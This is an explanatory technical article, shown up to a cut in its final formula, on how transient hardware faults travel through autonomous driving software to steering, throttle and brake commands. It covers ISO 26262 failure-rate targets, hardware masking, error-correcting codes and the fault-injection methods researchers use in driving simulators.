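# How transient hardware faults travel through an autonomous driving stack to steering, throttle and brake commands

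## Transient faults, the driving stack and the commands it sends

A transient hardware fault, or soft error, is a brief disturbance in a computer chip that corrupts a value without damaging the chip. Radiation, a power spike or an electrostatic discharge can cause one. Many times a second, an autonomous car's computer takes in camera images and other sensor readings and sends out actuation commands, the values that set the steering, throttle and brakes. A fault can corrupt a value anywhere along that path, and the error may disappear at once or change how the car moves.

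Transient hardware faults have become a more important subject as carmakers adopt neural networks, which need powerful chips. Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* that these chips are often made with processes of 7 nanometres or less, and that such chips are more susceptible to hardware faults than those the car industry used before.

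### Fault, error and failure

The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from the correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. In a car's computer, the fault is the physical disturbance, the error is the wrong value it leaves in a register or in memory, and the failure is the wrong behaviour that results. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines an error similarly. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* gives the definition as a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one.

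Whether an error counts as a failure depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose a flipped bit makes the perception software report a vehicle 80 metres ahead when it is actually 40 metres ahead. The perception software has failed because it delivered a wrong result. For the car as a whole, the wrong distance is still only an error because it has not yet changed how the car drives. Avižienis and colleagues describe the general case, in which a component's failure leaves an error inside the larger system, and the larger system fails only if that error reaches its outputs.

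Many errors never reach the steering, throttle or brake commands. The program may not use the wrong value again, or may overwrite it. Redundancy may also neutralise the error, even if it wasn't designed to do so. Masking means that a fault or error disappears before it affects the output under study.

### Transient faults and other sources of wrong values

A transient fault disappears without intervention, according to *transient fault* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary. An intermittent fault also disappears, but it comes back. A typical cause of intermittent faults is a component that is about to break down, according to FAME's *Fault* (2025), part of an EU-funded taxonomy for automated mobility. A permanent fault stays until someone repairs or replaces the part.

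Verification Academy's *Similar but Different* (2023) explains that engineers usually analyze a transient fault as a flipped bit and a permanent fault as a signal stuck at 0 or 1, a simplification that ISO 26262 allows. In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, a 2022 paper on the DiverseAV detection method, Jha, Cui and colleagues imitated both kinds of fault in software. They corrupted the result of one executed instruction for a transient fault, and the results of all executed instructions of one type for a permanent fault.

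Running the same computation again will normally expose a transient fault, because the disturbance has gone by then. But if the fault leaves a wrong value in memory that the software carries over from one moment to the next, that value can keep distorting commands until a reset.

Unlike transient faults, software bugs are mistakes people make when writing the program, so every copy contains them and they recur whenever the same conditions do. They are also common. *BRAUM* (Gan, Whatmough and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier survey that found 499 bugs in two widely used open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. A sensor fault, such as a failing camera that delivers a damaged image, corrupts the data before the computer processes it. An adversarial attack deliberately manipulates the input, for example by slightly changing an image so that a neural network classifies a stop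 sign as a green light.

Attackers can also cause hardware faults deliberately. Avižienis and colleagues mention someone heating memory chips with a hairdryer to provoke errors that defeat the software's security. The flipped bit is the same as one from a cosmic ray, but when and where it occurs is no longer random, so statistics about random faults do not apply. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) divides failures more coarsely, into systematic failures, which include those from bugs and design mistakes, and random hardware failures, which include those from transient faults.

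### One camera frame through a modular stack

A driving stack is the chain of software that leads from the sensors to the actuation commands. In a modular stack, each stage has its own task and passes a defined kind of data to other stages. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes such a stack and reports tests of two, Apollo 3.0 and NVIDIA's DriveAV, with a tool named DriveFI. A camera frame passes through the stack roughly as follows.

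The software first processes the sensor data. For a camera, it filters noise from the raw readings, adjusts gain and brightness, reconstructs full colour and may extract the regions that matter, then passes on a clean image. Other sensors have their own preprocessing. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, supplies a cloud of points.

Perception turns the image into a description of the scene. Neural networks and other vision algorithms find lane markings, signs, vehicles and pedestrians, and give each object a class and a distance. A fusion step merges these findings with those from the other sensors, often with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that weighs each new measurement against a forecast from earlier ones. Tracking then links the objects to those in previous frames, so that a vehicle stays in the record even if the software misses it once. The output is a world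 model, which contains the lanes, the objects, and derived quantities such as the closest obstacle in the car's path.

Localization estimates the car's position by comparing camera or lidar data with a map or by using GPS, then passes that estimate on. Prediction computes a likely trajectory for each object in the world model from its heading, speed and acceleration.

The planning module uses all of this to compute a collision-free trajectory along the roads that a routing module has already chosen. In Apollo, a timer starts this computation at a fixed frequency, and the module also reads the vehicle's current state. The control module converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake values. It commonly includes a PID controller, which calculates a correction from the current gap between the desired and measured values, the accumulated past gap and the gap's rate of change. Jha and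 colleagues write U for the raw commands and A for the commands after this smoothing. The computer sends A over the CAN bus, a network that connects the vehicle's electronic units, to the actuators, the mechanisms that turn the wheels and work the throttle and brakes. After the car moves, the next frame shows the scene from its new position.

In the open-source stack Autoware, localization feeds both perception and planning. A wrong position can therefore reach the planner directly or through perception.

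The whole cycle repeats about 10 to 100 times a second, according to the DiverseAV paper. The DriveFI paper puts production systems at 60 to 100 cycles a second, uses 30 in a worked example, and gives 7.5 hertz as the sampling rate of the slowest sensor in its experiments. At a motorway speed of 33.5 metres a second, a car covers a third of a metre per cycle at 100 hertz, 1.1 metres at 30 and more than 3 metres at 10. Jha and colleagues regard the high rate as one reason few transient faults do harm, since the stack soon recomputes its state from fresh data. That argument is good for values computed anew each cycle, but weaker for anything the stack keeps between cycles, such as the history of a tracked object.

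### When one network does most of the work

An end-to-end stack has far fewer stages, because a single neural network maps camera images to a path or directly to commands. An early example is NVIDIA's Dave-2, which Jha and colleagues describe as an end-to-end network with a PID controller. If the network outputs a path, a controller still has to turn it into commands, so an error has to pass through one more stage. If it outputs a steering angle, the network's last layer is very close to the actuators.

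Many errors in a modular stack appear as something an engineer can name, such as a missing lane or a wrong distance, and data from a second sensor may conflict with them. When a single network does the driving, an error inside it is one wrong number among a great many, and the network may not produce a separate list of objects for a later stage to check. Experiments are needed to determine whether this makes the network more fragile, since it may also absorb a small disturbance in one of its values.

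Many systems fall between the two designs. Hegde and colleagues studied lane-keeping functions in which a network named YoloP extracts the lane from the camera image and a conventional controller steers. Autoware's roadmap, *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, treats the modular design as the traditional starting point, and Autoware now also supports end-to-end driving models. In the Autoware 2.0 architecture, generators propose candidate trajectories, and a selector checks them and picks one. The selector might stop some corrupted trajectories, but it does not run yet in release 2.0.0, where the user chooses one generator at launch.

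### What can become of a fault

Often nothing happens. The hardware or the software masks the fault, and the car sends the commands it would have sent anyway.

A fault can also make the program crash or hang. Engineers call either result a detectable uncorrectable error (DUE), meaning that the error can be detected but the system cannot correct it in place.

The program may instead keep running and deliver a wrong output that no mechanism reports, which is called silent data corruption (SDC). The SDC rate depends on which output is checked. Jha and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the rate reached 20% for the neural networks used in perception. In their 2019 experiments on DriveAV and Apollo 3.0, 1.93% of random single-bit injections silently corrupted the actuation commands, and 7.35% caused hangs or operating system kernel crashes. Unlike the 20%, which is for network outputs, the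 1.93% is for the output of the whole stack, including filters, fusion and control. The experiments also differed in software and method, so the gap does not directly measure how much the later stages mask.

A wrong command is not necessarily dangerous. The car may brake slightly too hard for one cycle, and then the control loop uses new measurements to bring it back on course. Gan and colleagues call their count of corrupted commands a conservative analysis of safety for this reason. The car's motion becomes unsafe when it needs more distance to stop than it has free, which depends on the road as much as on the error. Excess throttle that would be harmless on an empty street can cause a collision if the car is close behind a lorry.

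Engineers often prefer a crash of the driving computer to a slightly wrong steering angle, because a crash is easy to detect. A crash raises an exception, and a hang interrupts the heartbeat, a periodic signal that shows a process is alive. Jha and colleagues note that practical driving systems include a fail-back system that keeps the vehicle safe after a DUE. In the stack described in the DriveFI paper, a monitor alerts a "Guardian module" when a module or the hardware fails, and the Guardian module selects an action to prevent an accident. Silent corruption triggers none of these safeguards, so the actuators carry out the wrong value as they would any other.

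Stopping when a fault is detected is not always safe. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish systems that fall silent when they halt from systems whose output sticks at a constant value, and a stuck throttle command is not a safe state. Under Part 5 of the standard (ISO, 2018), a safety mechanism does not effectively cover a fault that can occur at any time if detection and reaction together take longer than the fault tolerant time interval, roughly the time before the fault could produce a hazard. Part 5 also provides for functions whose loss is itself hazardous, and holds them to the same hardware targets as the rest. Steering in a car with no attentive driver is probably one such function. Because the stack masks so many errors, a detector that reacts to every masked error also takes the car out of service without making it safer.

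### FIT and the ISO 26262 target

Engineers state hardware failure rates in FIT (failures in time). One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Circuit types such as logic and dense memory fail at different rates, so engineers add up the rates for each type of circuit and each type of fault to get a chip's base rate, as Verification Academy describes.

ISO 26262 grades its requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most stringent. A safety goal is a top-level requirement, such as avoiding unintended steering. At level D, the commonly cited target is a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour that random hardware failures will violate a safety goal. This limit is equivalent to 10 violations per billion hours, or 10 FIT.

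Two percentage targets accompany it. The single-point fault metric must reach 99%, so at most 1% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware may come from faults that violate the goal directly and escape every safety mechanism. The latent-fault metric, which covers faults that go unnoticed until a second fault makes them dangerous, must reach 90%. The chip maker Renesas gives the example of a broken clock monitor followed by a fault in the clock. *AURIX™ MCU*, a guide to the analysis from the chip maker Infineon, lists the same three targets.

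The ISO target of 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, applies to an item, meaning a complete vehicle function such as power steering. It applies to each safety goal separately, as an average over the operating life. The chip is one of several contributors, but people often quote the figure as a limit for the chip. Jha and colleagues, for example, write that the standard mandates less than 10 FIT for the system on chip. Where an item consists of several systems, up to ten, the manufacturer may in some cases allot the full 10⁻⁸ per hour to each. The table with the figure is only a "possible source" of targets, alongside data from similar, well-trusted designs, and according to a note its values have no absolute significance. Manufacturers may also choose a second method, which evaluates the contribution of each hardware part individually.

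The analysis includes transient faults when they are shown to be relevant, for instance because of the chip technology. The manufacturer can then either set a separate single-point fault target for them or argue qualitatively that the chip's internal mechanisms handle them.

Ten FIT is one violation per 100 million hours. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, accumulate 365 million hours a year, so a fleet exactly at the limit would see three or four violations of that safety goal annually. A chip with a raw rate of 1,000 FIT would meet the limit only if at least 99% of its faults were harmless or were handled in time by some mechanism. Masked faults count toward that 99%, because ISO lets analysts consider the proportion of safe faults when they determine how well a part is covered. The manufacturer therefore has to add less protection when more errors are masked before they reach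 the actuators.

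## From a particle strike to a wrong number in a program

Much of the masking that ISO lets a manufacturer count takes place inside the chip, before any driving software uses a wrong value. A transient fault often starts with a neutron, produced when a cosmic ray collides with the atmosphere. Impurities in a chip's packaging can also cause faults by emitting alpha particles.

### How a strike flips a bit

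*Modeling the Effect of Technology Trends on the Soft Error Rate* (Shivakumar, Kistler and colleagues, 2002) describes how a particle strike can flip a stored bit. A neutron that crosses a transistor leaves a dense track of electric charge, and the circuit collects part of it as a very short pulse of current. In a memory cell, the bit flips if the collected charge exceeds the critical charge, the minimum needed to flip it. The cell then holds the wrong bit until the next write.

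The rate of such flips is proportional to

F × A × exp(−Qcrit / Qs)

where F is the flux of neutrons, A is the area sensitive to strikes, Qcrit is the critical charge and Qs measures how efficiently the circuit collects charge. Smaller transistors have a lower critical charge, which raises the rate. They also collect less charge and present a smaller target, which lowers it, but designers put many more of them on each chip.

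A strike in the logic gates that do the calculating has a longer way to go. The current pulse becomes a voltage pulse, which does lasting harm only if it travels through the gates to a latch, a circuit that captures and holds a bit once per clock cycle. Three kinds of masking can stop it:

- Logical masking happens when another input already determines a gate's output. An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever the pulse does to the other input.
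- Electrical masking happens when each gate on the way weakens the pulse until it is too small to matter.
- Timing masking, or latching-window masking, happens when the pulse reaches the latch at a moment when the latch is not capturing its input.

Shivakumar and colleagues give a simple formula for the probability that a latch captures a pulse. If the pulse lasts for a time d, the latch needs a stable input for a time w, and the clock cycle lasts c, the probability is (d − w)/c. A pulse shorter than w is never captured, and one longer than c + w always is. A 100-picosecond pulse at a latch with a 40-picosecond window and a 500-picosecond cycle has a 12% chance of being captured. A faster clock shortens c, so latches capture more pulses.

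Researchers predicted in 2002 that by 2011 logic would cause as many soft errors per chip as unprotected memory. *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack* (Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, 2021) still puts the raw failure rate of logic very low compared with that of storage, so the forecast looks too high for the processors studied there.

### Values that no instruction uses

A flipped bit in a latch or memory cell does no harm if the program never uses the corrupted value. For example, processors guess which way a program will branch and start some instructions early. If the guess is wrong, they discard the results of those instructions, including any corrupted values.

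The architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) summarizes this masking as the probability that a transient fault in a given hardware structure, such as a cache, will visibly affect the program through a wrong output or a crash. The AVF of a branch predictor, the circuit that makes those guesses, is zero because a wrong guess slows the program but does not change its result. The AVF of the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, is close to 100%.

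Engineers calculate a structure's failure rate in FIT by multiplying its number of bits by the failure rate of one bit and by the AVF. For example, a million bits of memory at 0.001 FIT each would total 1,000 FIT. With an AVF of 3%, only 30 FIT of that would affect the program. Masking in the driving software would still have to remove two thirds of those 30 FIT to reach 10 FIT.

An AVF of a few percent is realistic for a GPU, the highly parallel processor that runs most neural networks. *GPU Reliability Assessment* (Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) simulated flips in the register files, shared memory and caches of an NVIDIA design running 11 programs, and every program had an AVF below about 5%. The paper also tested a faster method, which flips bits in the results of executed instructions. With that method, the share of harmful flips was often many times higher and reached about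 75%, because it hits only values in current use and so skips all the masking described so far. The two methods ranked programs by vulnerability in opposite order in 23 of the 55 possible pairs.

A chip built for neural networks shows a similar gap. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) injected nearly 42 million transient faults while ten image classifiers ran, modelling the hardware as an 8 × 8 grid of units that multiply 8-bit integers. On average, 0.55% of faults in the hardware model changed the network's top answer, compared with 2.98% of bit flips made directly in the software's variables. Some faults are masked because a corrupted weight has no effect when the grid multiplies it by zero. The grid can also magnify an error, because its units pass weights along each row. A weight corrupted near the start of a row therefore enters more multiplications than one corrupted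 near the end.

### What ECC covers

An error-correcting code (ECC) protects stored bits. When the hardware writes a word to memory, it also writes a few check bits calculated from that word. It uses them to find and repair a flipped bit when it reads the word back. The usual codes can correct one wrong bit per word. Jha and colleagues left caches, memory and register files out of their 2019 GPU fault injections because ECC protects them.

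Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAVE*, a paper on shielding neural networks from flipped memory bits, that many off-the-shelf GPUs lack error-correcting codes (ECC). ECC uses 10% to 20% more memory and reduces performance by 2% to 3%. A burst of radiation can also flip more bits in one word than the code can correct.

Even when ECC covers all memory, it leaves much of the processor unprotected, including the arithmetic units, the schedulers that distribute work across a GPU, and the pipeline registers that hold unfinished work between processing steps. If an error in one of these places produces a wrong number, the hardware calculates check bits that match that number when storing it in memory, so ECC cannot detect the error.

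A fault in unprotected memory can also corrupt a finished result. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos describe a value that the program has written and will not read again. If a bit flips while the value is in a cache, and another device then fetches it directly, the output is wrong even though every instruction ran correctly. Such cases made up 29% on average of the faults that got past masking in their simulated processors. A steering command could be corrupted this way after the last software check, while it waits in unprotected memory for the network hardware to send it.

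### Computed and stored errors

The stack recomputes most values every cycle, so a fault that corrupts one multiplication in a neural network normally makes the output wrong for at most one camera frame.

A network's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The software normally loads them once and reads them for every frame, so a flipped bit in a weight stays flipped until something rewrites the weight. At 30 frames a second, the network uses the wrong weight on 108,000 frames in an hour.

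Zheng and colleagues found that a single flipped bit in GPU memory could lower the accuracy of the image classifiers and robot-control model they tested by up to 99%, though many other bits made no difference when flipped. Stored weights stay constant during driving, so software can check them against a clean copy, but it has no such copy for a newly computed result.

Experiments need to distinguish brief calculation errors from errors that persist in stored values. An injection that corrupts the result of one instruction imitates the first kind, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a weight that stays wrong for the rest of the drive.

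### What one flipped bit does to a throttle value

The size of an error depends on which bit flips and on the number format. Consider a throttle command of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. The format uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. For 0.2 the bits are

0 01111100 10011001100110011001101

The exponent bits stand for 124, and the format subtracts 127 to get an exponent of −3. The fraction bits stand for 1.6, so the value is 1.6 × 2⁻³, or 0.2.

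| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.2 |
| Top exponent bit | about 6.8 × 10³⁷ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.4 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.1375 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.2, changed by about 0.000000015 |

Only one of the 32 possible flips, the one in the top exponent bit, gives a value above 1. Five other exponent flips reduce the throttle to 0.0125 or less, and the remaining two raise it to 0.4 or 0.8. All 23 fraction flips leave it between 0.1375 and about 0.231. A check that the throttle lies between 0 and 1 would catch the enormous value and the negative one, but not 0.4 or 0.8.

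The jump from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷ also occurred in an experiment by Chai, Liu and colleagues (*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, 2026), who flipped bits in the registers of an NVIDIA A100 GPU while it ran language models. In one run, a flip in the top exponent bit caused the jump, and later multiplications spread the error until the model's output was wrong. Flips in that position silently changed the output in 23.4% of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. Flips of the sign bit did much less harm, because later steps in the network often cancelled their effect.

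An 8-bit integer cannot produce such extremes. Suppose the software represents throttle from 0 to 1 by the whole numbers from 0 to 255, so that 0.2 becomes 51. Flipping the top bit gives 179, or about 0.70, and flipping the lowest gives 50, or about 0.196. No flip can move the throttle outside the range from 0 to 1, but half of the eight possible flips change it by more than 0.06, compared with 10 of the 32 in the floating-point version.

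Networks that use 8-bit integers usually add up their products in a 32-bit integer, where a flipped high bit can cause a far larger error than in an 8-bit one. Converting the sum back to 8 bits normally limits an out-of-range value to the nearest 8-bit limit, which may still be badly wrong.

### Error patterns in real GPU circuits

The throttle example assumes that exactly one bit flips. Tung, Huang and colleagues ran the largest test of that assumption on a modern GPU in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). They simulated a data-centre GPU, reduced to two processing blocks, gate by gate as it ran 63 small programs that added and multiplied numbers or matrices in several formats. In each run they held one signal at 0 or 1, then compared the final memory with that of a golden run. The simulations took over three million simulator hours and produced about 25,000 silent corruptions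 and 28,000 crashes or hangs.

The silent corruptions contained about 600 million wrong values. Of these, 50.68% were zeros in place of the correct number, and 48.31% were other bit flips that left an ordinary number. Only 1.01% were special values: 0.39% were NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0) and 0.62% were plus or minus infinity. Software that checks only for NaN and infinity would miss nearly all the wrong values.

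When a bit flip left an ordinary number, it changed only one bit of that number less than 40% of the time. Low-order bits changed most often and exponent bits least. Wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth address, because a GPU handles data in parallel groups that share circuits.

These percentages count wrong values, not faults, and a silent corruption involved 24,000 wrong values on average. A fault in the control logic that wiped out half of an output therefore contributes far more to them than one that corrupted a single sum. The zeros also depend partly on the set-up, because the output memory initially held zeros and a fault that stopped a calculation left them there. In a driving program that reuses its memory, the same fault might leave values from the previous frame instead.

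A signal held at 0 or 1 is a permanent fault, and Tung and colleagues themselves write that a memory bit flip can stand in for a transient one. Earlier results for transient faults suggest that a bit flip is a suitable stand-in for faults in memory but not in the rest of the chip. Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*, injected over 1.5 million transient faults into a model of the G80, an old NVIDIA design. The faults targeted the arithmetic units, pipeline registers and schedulers, which memory ECC does not cover. In the large majority of silent corruptions, about 24 bits of the result were wrong. A scheduler fault that silently corrupted results affected an average of 28 of the 32 parallel threads in a group, while such a fault in an ordinary arithmetic unit affected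 only one thread.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues then injected the recorded errors into eight larger programs, including the object-detection network YOLOv3. Single-bit injection underestimated the error rate by 18% on average and by up to 48%. The underestimate matters most for chips with ECC, because ECC usually corrects the single-bit flips that such experiments imitate best.

Experiments that flip one bit in an instruction's result thus understate the average error when a real fault would have changed many bits or many threads. They also overstate the danger of faults, because they inject errors after the point where the hardware could have masked them. Jha and colleagues acknowledge this second problem in their own injections. Their figure of 1.93% for silently corrupted actuation commands is therefore a share of errors already present in an instruction's result, and a much smaller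 share of particle strikes would corrupt a command.

The extent to which the two biases cancel is unknown, so single-bit results are better for comparing parts of a program than for predicting failures per hour. Even the comparisons can be wrong, as the reversed pairs in Yang and colleagues' tests show. Some researchers now take their error patterns from circuit simulations. For example, *LLM-PRISM*, a 2026 study of permanent faults, uses more than 6,000 patterns recorded from a model of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Single-bit flips remain common, though, and are used in *BitIR* (2026), a tool for comparing GPUs from different makers.

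### Why errors in CPU code cause more crashes

A general-purpose processor, or CPU, spends much of its time on addresses, loop counters and decisions about which instruction comes next. Most wrong addresses point to memory the program isn't allowed to access, so the hardware raises an exception that stops the program. A corrupted instruction may be invalid or send the program to the wrong place. But in floating-point arithmetic almost any pattern of bits is a valid number, so the calculation continues with the corrupted value.

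Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos saw this difference in simulated Arm processors running ten programs. Errors that changed an instruction, or where it got its data, caused many crashes. Errors that changed only the data mostly led to silent corruption. Experiments that corrupt only data can therefore be misleading about how faults affect a CPU. For a program named sha, silent corruption appeared to be the main danger in such experiments, but faults injected into the hardware mostly caused crashes.

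The effect of a fault depends more on what the corrupted value is used for than on the type of chip. GPUs also calculate addresses, and integer instructions do much of that work. When Chai and colleagues flipped bits in integer instructions, the usual result was a crash. Floating-point instructions accounted for 59% of the silent corruptions. An address error can also be silent if the wrong address is valid. In one of their runs, the GPU calculated the correct number but wrote it to the wrong place in memory.

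## How faults are injected into a simulated driving system

DriveFI and similar tools use fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting a value in a running system to observe the effect. Real transient faults are too rare to wait for on the road, so researchers cause the errors themselves, usually in a driving simulator. A common choice is CARLA, an open-source program that generates streets, traffic and sensor readings, and moves the car according to the commands it receives.

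### One experiment from start to finish

In the 2019 DriveFI tests, which followed the usual procedure, Jha and colleagues first chose a scenario with a road, some traffic, and a fixed start and destination. A run lasted 500 camera frames with NVIDIA's DriveAV and 2,400 with Apollo. They ran each scenario 50 times without injecting a fault and used these "golden runs" as the reference.

Next, they profiled the software to find which instructions the GPU executes during the drive. The tool used this profile to generate a fault plan, which lists the instruction or variable to corrupt, when to corrupt it, and the wrong value to insert. Every executed instruction had the same chance of being selected, so frequently run code received more injections.

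The scenario then restarted. When the software reached the chosen instruction, the tool flipped one or two bits in the instruction's result and did not intervene again. The stack calculated its commands from whatever values the error left, and the simulator moved the car accordingly until the run ended.

The last step was to classify the outcome. A run without a crash or hang counted as masked if its actuation commands matched those of the golden runs, and as silent data corruption if they didn't. Jha and colleagues also recorded a hazard if the car came within 1 metre of the closest obstacle in its path, or strayed 0.80 metres from the lane centre, which was enough to leave the lane.

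Some planned injections never happen. In one scenario of the 2022 DiverseAV tests, only 203 of 500 planned CPU injections took effect. Jha and colleagues left out the injections that never took effect and reported that 41.2% of the CPU injections ended in a crash or hang. The figure would have been 29% if they had counted all planned injections.

Each GPU injection in DriveFI took about five minutes, so the 800 injections for one scenario took 2.7 days. A DiverseAV run took about ten minutes but covered only 30 to 60 seconds of simulated driving. Gan and colleagues ran 14,196 injections into Autoware in 30 days, or about one every three minutes.

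### Why the loop has to be closed

Researchers could replay recorded sensor data, such as KITTI's camera and lidar recordings from real drives, instead of using a simulator, but the recordings would not change in response to the car's commands.

Recorded driving data can show whether an error changes the stack's output for a given frame. It can't show whether the car recovers or whether small errors add up to a collision, because the recorded images don't change in response to the car's commands. If an error makes a car on a real road brake hard for a moment, the car drops back, the vehicle ahead looks smaller in the next image, and the stack speeds up again to close the gap. A recording would keep showing the vehicle at its old distance. Jha and colleagues ruled out KITTI, a dataset of recorded drives, for the DiverseAV injections for this reason.

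A closed-loop simulation can also leave out the effects of delays. The DiverseAV tests ran CARLA in synchronous mode, in which the simulator advances only after the driving software responds. A fault that only slows the software is therefore harmless in these tests, but a real car would keep moving during the delay.

### Where to put the error

Researchers can insert the error at several levels, from a single circuit to the output of a whole software module.

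| Level | Fidelity to real faults | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates or registers of a simulated chip | High | Far too slow for a whole drive | Most of the driving stack and the car's motion |
| Results of executed instructions | Moderate: real software, simplified errors | Minutes per run | Masking inside the chip, and usually memory and control circuits |
| Network weights and activations | Good for stored weights, low for calculation errors | Little more than running the network | How the chip does the arithmetic, and code outside the network |
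| Module outputs | Low | Minutes per run, plus changes to the source code | How often a hardware fault would produce the chosen value |
| Embedded hardware in the loop | Realistic timing, but errors only as realistic as the injector | About 12 minutes per run, plus equipment | Those of the injector |

A gate-level model simulates each logic gate. A register-transfer model is somewhat coarser and describes the chip as registers with logic between them. Both are very slow. When Tonetto and colleagues simulated a full chip at register-transfer level, the first layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, took 1 hour and 16 minutes to calculate. A one-minute drive at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, so that layer alone would take 95 days.

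Simulators such as gem5 are faster than gate-level simulators because they model a processor's registers, caches and pipeline but not its individual gates. *CHAOS*, by Vinciguerra, Russo and colleagues (2026), is an injector for gem5 that can flip bits in registers, caches and main memory. It can imitate errors in stored data, which most injections into driving software leave out. Several earlier gem5 injectors are closed-source, and the open-source ones no longer work with current versions of gem5.

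Most of the driving experiments corrupt the results of instructions on a real processor. SASSIFI and NVBitFI do this for NVIDIA GPUs, and PINFI does it for CPUs. LLFI works one step further from the hardware, on the intermediate code a compiler produces before it generates machine instructions. According to *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022), NVBitFI can inject faults into software libraries that SASSIFI cannot. NVBitFI can flip one bit or two adjacent bits, or replace the whole result with zero or a random value. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a modified NVBitFI that corrupts a result in all the parallel threads of a group at once, which is closer to some of the error patterns in real GPU circuits.

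Gan and colleagues used a simpler method. Their tool paused a running Autoware process, flipped a random bit in a random register and let the process continue. The program may no longer need the value in that register, so this method captures some of the masking that NVBitFI misses because it corrupts newly computed results.

In 2019, Jha and colleagues could not inject GPU faults into Apollo because their injector and Apollo needed different driver versions, so all the DriveFI results for GPU faults come from DriveAV.

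Tools such as PyTorchFI corrupt a neural network's weights or its activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next. They closely imitate a flipped bit in a stored weight but are less suitable for calculation errors. A flipped bit in one register can corrupt several of a layer's outputs, and these tools don't model how the chip divides a layer among its circuits.

DriveFI overwrote module outputs such as the distance to an obstacle, the lane type or the throttle value. It set variables with fixed limits to their minimum or maximum. It only doubled or halved positions and speeds, because the stack might have detected larger changes. It could also change an object's class or make the object disappear. These tests show how much error the rest of the stack can tolerate, but they don't show how often a particle strike would lead to an error such as full throttle.

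In a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test, the driving software runs on the kind of computer a car might carry. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) ran CARLA on a workstation and the driving software on an NVIDIA Jetson board, connected by an Ethernet cable. The board received camera images 10 times a second and sent commands 100 times a second. Delays and uneven scheduling on the board affect the simulated car, as they would a real one. But the bit flips still came from LLFI and NVBitFI, so the errors were no more realistic than on a workstation.

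Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that the equipment costs less than $5,000 and that 1,000 runs take 200 hours. Preparing the scenarios by hand adds about 12 hours for each type of fault. They trained a language model to write the scenario programs instead, which cut preparation to 10 minutes per type. For the modular stack, 96% of the generated programs compiled, and 93% of those ran successfully. In a campaign with 20 fault types, the total time would fall from 440 hours to 203, of which the runs still take 200.

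### Joining two levels

Tonetto and colleagues' tool, ENFOR-SA, combines the speed of software with the detail of a register-transfer model. The software library PyTorch runs a neural network up to the layer under test. ENFOR-SA then turns that layer into a matrix multiplication and cuts out one tile, a block small enough for the chip's grid of multiplying units. A register-transfer model of the grid calculates the tile cycle by cycle, and ENFOR-SA flips a bit in one register during the calculation. The result goes back into the layer's output, and PyTorch runs the rest of the network.

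Only the grid needs a detailed model, so the tool leaves out the processor core, the caches and the memory controllers. This alone cuts the time for the ResNet-50 layer from 76 minutes to about 6 seconds. Because each injection runs a single tile through the model, whole campaigns took on average only 6% longer than campaigns that flip bits in software variables.

ENFOR-SA is fast partly because of how it inserts the error. HDFIT, an older tool, adds injection code to every register assignment in the chip's description, 632 of them for an 8 × 8 grid. ENFOR-SA instead uses the order in which the simulator updates registers. It flips a bit in one register just before a clock step, the next register copies the wrong value, and the first register then receives its correct new data. In a comparison, both tools produced identical faulty results, but HDFIT took about twice as long.

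The detailed model also includes faults that have no counterpart among the software's variables. Each unit in the grid has a control bit that marks incoming data as valid. If a fault clears this bit, the unit skips one multiplication. Another bit makes a unit take the running total from the unit above, and a fault in this bit also corrupts every unit further down the column. Faults in these control bits changed ResNet-50's top answer in about 1% of cases in the top row of the grid and about 0.4% in the bottom row. A designer could use this difference to decide which units to protect first. But Tonetto and colleagues tested image classifiers, so their results do not cover steering commands, and the model leaves out the memories that feed the grid.

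### Checking injection against radiation

Exposing a chip to a particle beam causes real faults at a much higher rate than normal. The chip runs at full speed, but researchers cannot choose where a particle strikes and see little of what happens inside the chip. Fault injection lets them choose where a fault occurs and follow its effects, but it is slower and the faults are less realistic. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (Hari, Rech and colleagues, 2020) combines the two methods.

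They placed GPUs in a neutron beam while small test programs repeated one type of instruction, such as an addition, and recorded how often the result came out wrong and in what way. They then used SASSIFI to inject the same kinds of error into complete programs and measured how often each kind silently corrupted the program's output. The failure rate of a program in FIT is

FIT = s × Σₙ fₙ × Σₘ (rₙₘ × pₙₘ)

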